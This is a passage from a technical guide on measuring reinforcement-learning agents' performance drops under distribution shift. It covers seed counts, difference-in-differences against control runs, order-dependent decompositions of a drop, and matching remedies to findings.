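*What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates how many seeds are needed to compare two groups of agents. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05, detecting a difference of 0.05 takes 16 seeds per group, a difference of 0.03 takes 44, and a difference of 0.02 takes 99. Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many seeds. The calculation uses a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

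These numbers apply when the groups are trained separately, as they are when type C's share varies. The four test sets need fewer seeds because the same agents play all of them. The evaluator can calculate the split for each agent, then a confidence interval for each term across agents. This cancels differences that raise or lower an agent's return equally on every test set.

Adding training seeds can't make up for testing on too few levels. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) separates three sources of variation in a comparison of two agent designs: the training seeds, the test maps and the randomness of each evaluation. It concludes that claims about maps outside its test panel need more maps, not more seeds. Similarly, testing 50 agents on the same five type C levels would give a precise estimate of performance on those levels but a poor estimate for type C as a whole.

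### Introducing a shift halfway through

Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, propose measuring the effect of a shift over time. In their Atari experiments, a trained agent plays 100 games, and the shift begins after the 50th. A control copy with the same random seeds plays all 100 games without the shift. The estimated effect is a *difference-in-differences*, the change in the shifted agent's average return minus the change in the control's. Because the two copies behave identically until the shift, this equals the difference between their average returns afterwards.

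Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge that the first halves are identical only if the environment is deterministic apart from its seed. A control group is still useful in a random environment, but a single pair of runs no longer shows exactly what the agent would have done without the shift, so the evaluator has to average over many runs.

The shift in the Atari games was an attack that altered the image slightly to mislead the network as much as possible. After it began, PPO agents generally lost at least as much return as A2C agents. When the attacks came at random instead, PPO's predicted returns were mostly higher than A2C's, but the difference was clear only in Pong. These results are compatible because PPO scores higher than A2C in all these games without attacks, so it can lose more return and still score higher. An evaluator should therefore report the return after the shift as well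 as the size of the drop.

In another experiment, five agents jointly controlled a simulated power system. Replacing one or two of them with agents from a different trained team made little difference, but replacing three cut performance sharply. Replacing one with an untrained agent cut it even more. An agent's teammates are part of its environment, so a list of level types for a team should include the team's members.

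For shifts that the evaluator can't schedule, Fujimoto and colleagues fit a trend to the measured returns and forecast the next 100 episodes with a 99% prediction interval. Forecasting a trend makes sense if conditions are steadily getting worse. In their random-attack Atari tests, however, the agents had stopped learning and the chance of an attack was constant, so there was no lasting trend to forecast and an average would have worked as well.

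Both methods measure an agent that has finished training, whereas the shift adaptation score of Wibowo and colleagues mainly measures relearning. Neither of the two methods separates new situations from rare ones, but the evaluator can do that by running the comparison with the control separately for each level type.

### How the split can go wrong

The size of each term depends on choices that the evaluator makes. Here are five splits of the same drop of 0.37:

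| Choice | Frequencies | Within types | New types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweight A and B, then add C | 0.27 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Add C, then reweight A and B | 0.22 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Treat B and C as one type | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Treat every level as its own type | – | – | 0.37 |
| Use a shared distribution | 0.05 | 0 | 0.32 (rare or new) |

The first two rows differ only in the order of the changes, and the attribution depends on that order. *Group-Level Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) discusses the same dependence in economics, where the result changes with the reference group. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses Shapley values, a game-theory method that averages over all orders. Here that would give 0.24 for frequencies and 0.13 for the new type. Since the four test sets supply both orders directly, reporting both is more informative than averaging them.

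The next two rows depend on how the evaluator divides levels into types. If the evaluator merges B and C, the support shift disappears from the results. If every level is its own type, every fresh level counts as a new type, and the whole drop looks like a support shift.

A type that is too broad can also make a change in how often levels appear look like a change within the type. Suppose type A contains clear levels, where the agent's return is 0.95, and foggy ones, where it is 0.65. In training, five in six were clear, so the average return was 0.9. If only half are clear in the test, the average is 0.8. This drop within type A contributed 0.05 in the longer example. If clear and foggy levels are treated as separate types, the frequency term rises from 0.27 to 0.32 and the term for changes within types falls to zero.

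Repeating the split with different boundaries or features can expose such problems, but trying many splits will eventually produce a striking result by chance. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) looks for subgroups that a shift affects badly, and asks an expert to choose in advance the smallest group and the smallest shift worth considering. Someone evaluating agents can do the same.

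The last row uses a method that Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed for classifiers. It compares training and test through a *shared distribution* concentrated on cases that are common in both:

$$s(x)\;\propto\;\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

For the three types, the shared distribution is 86% type A and 14% type B, and the agent's return on it is 0.82. Going from training to the shared distribution lowers the return by 0.05, and going from there to the test lowers it by another 0.32. Most of type B's contribution has moved to the second term because that term combines rare cases with cases that never occurred. Cai and colleagues call the allocation between the two terms somewhat arbitrary. The method is useful when nobody can list the types, but it can't show whether a drop came from a support shift. A related method,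 *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024), assumes that the supports overlap, so the evaluator would have to remove type C before using it.

### From finding to response

Cai and colleagues give examples of three different remedies, using a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job:

- A model trained only on people aged 25 or under was right for 66% of the general population. Training on people of all ages raised this to 73%.
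- When the training data included older people but too few of them, reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.
- A model trained in West Virginia was right for 61% of people in Maryland. The relationship between its inputs and employment had changed because the inputs left out education, which differed between the states. Adding education raised accuracy to 70% without any training data from Maryland.

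Each remedy suits one term of the split. For agents, the attainable return also matters because it shows whether more training is likely to help. If developers can't collect missing levels, they may be able to generate data for them. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) estimates data for levels close to a training level by assuming that the dynamics and rewards change smoothly with the level's parameters. That assumption would fail if the new level reversed the controls.

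| Finding | Response | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| Low return in a rare familiar type, but a specialist does much better | Train more on that type | Whether this lowers the return in common types |
| Low return in a type missing from training, but a specialist does much better | Collect or generate levels of that type | Whether the new levels match the conditions of use |
| Low return in any type, and a specialist does no better | Restrict deployment, or redesign the task or the agent's sensors | Whether the specialist trained for long enough |
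| Low return in any type, and retraining isn't possible | Restrict deployment to the other types | Whether anyone can recognise the type before the agent acts |
| Changed return within a familiar type | Investigate the dynamics, observations and rewards | Whether a hidden subtype has become more common |
| Terms that change greatly with the order or the type boundaries | Test more levels before choosing a remedy | Whether every version of the split supports the same remedy |
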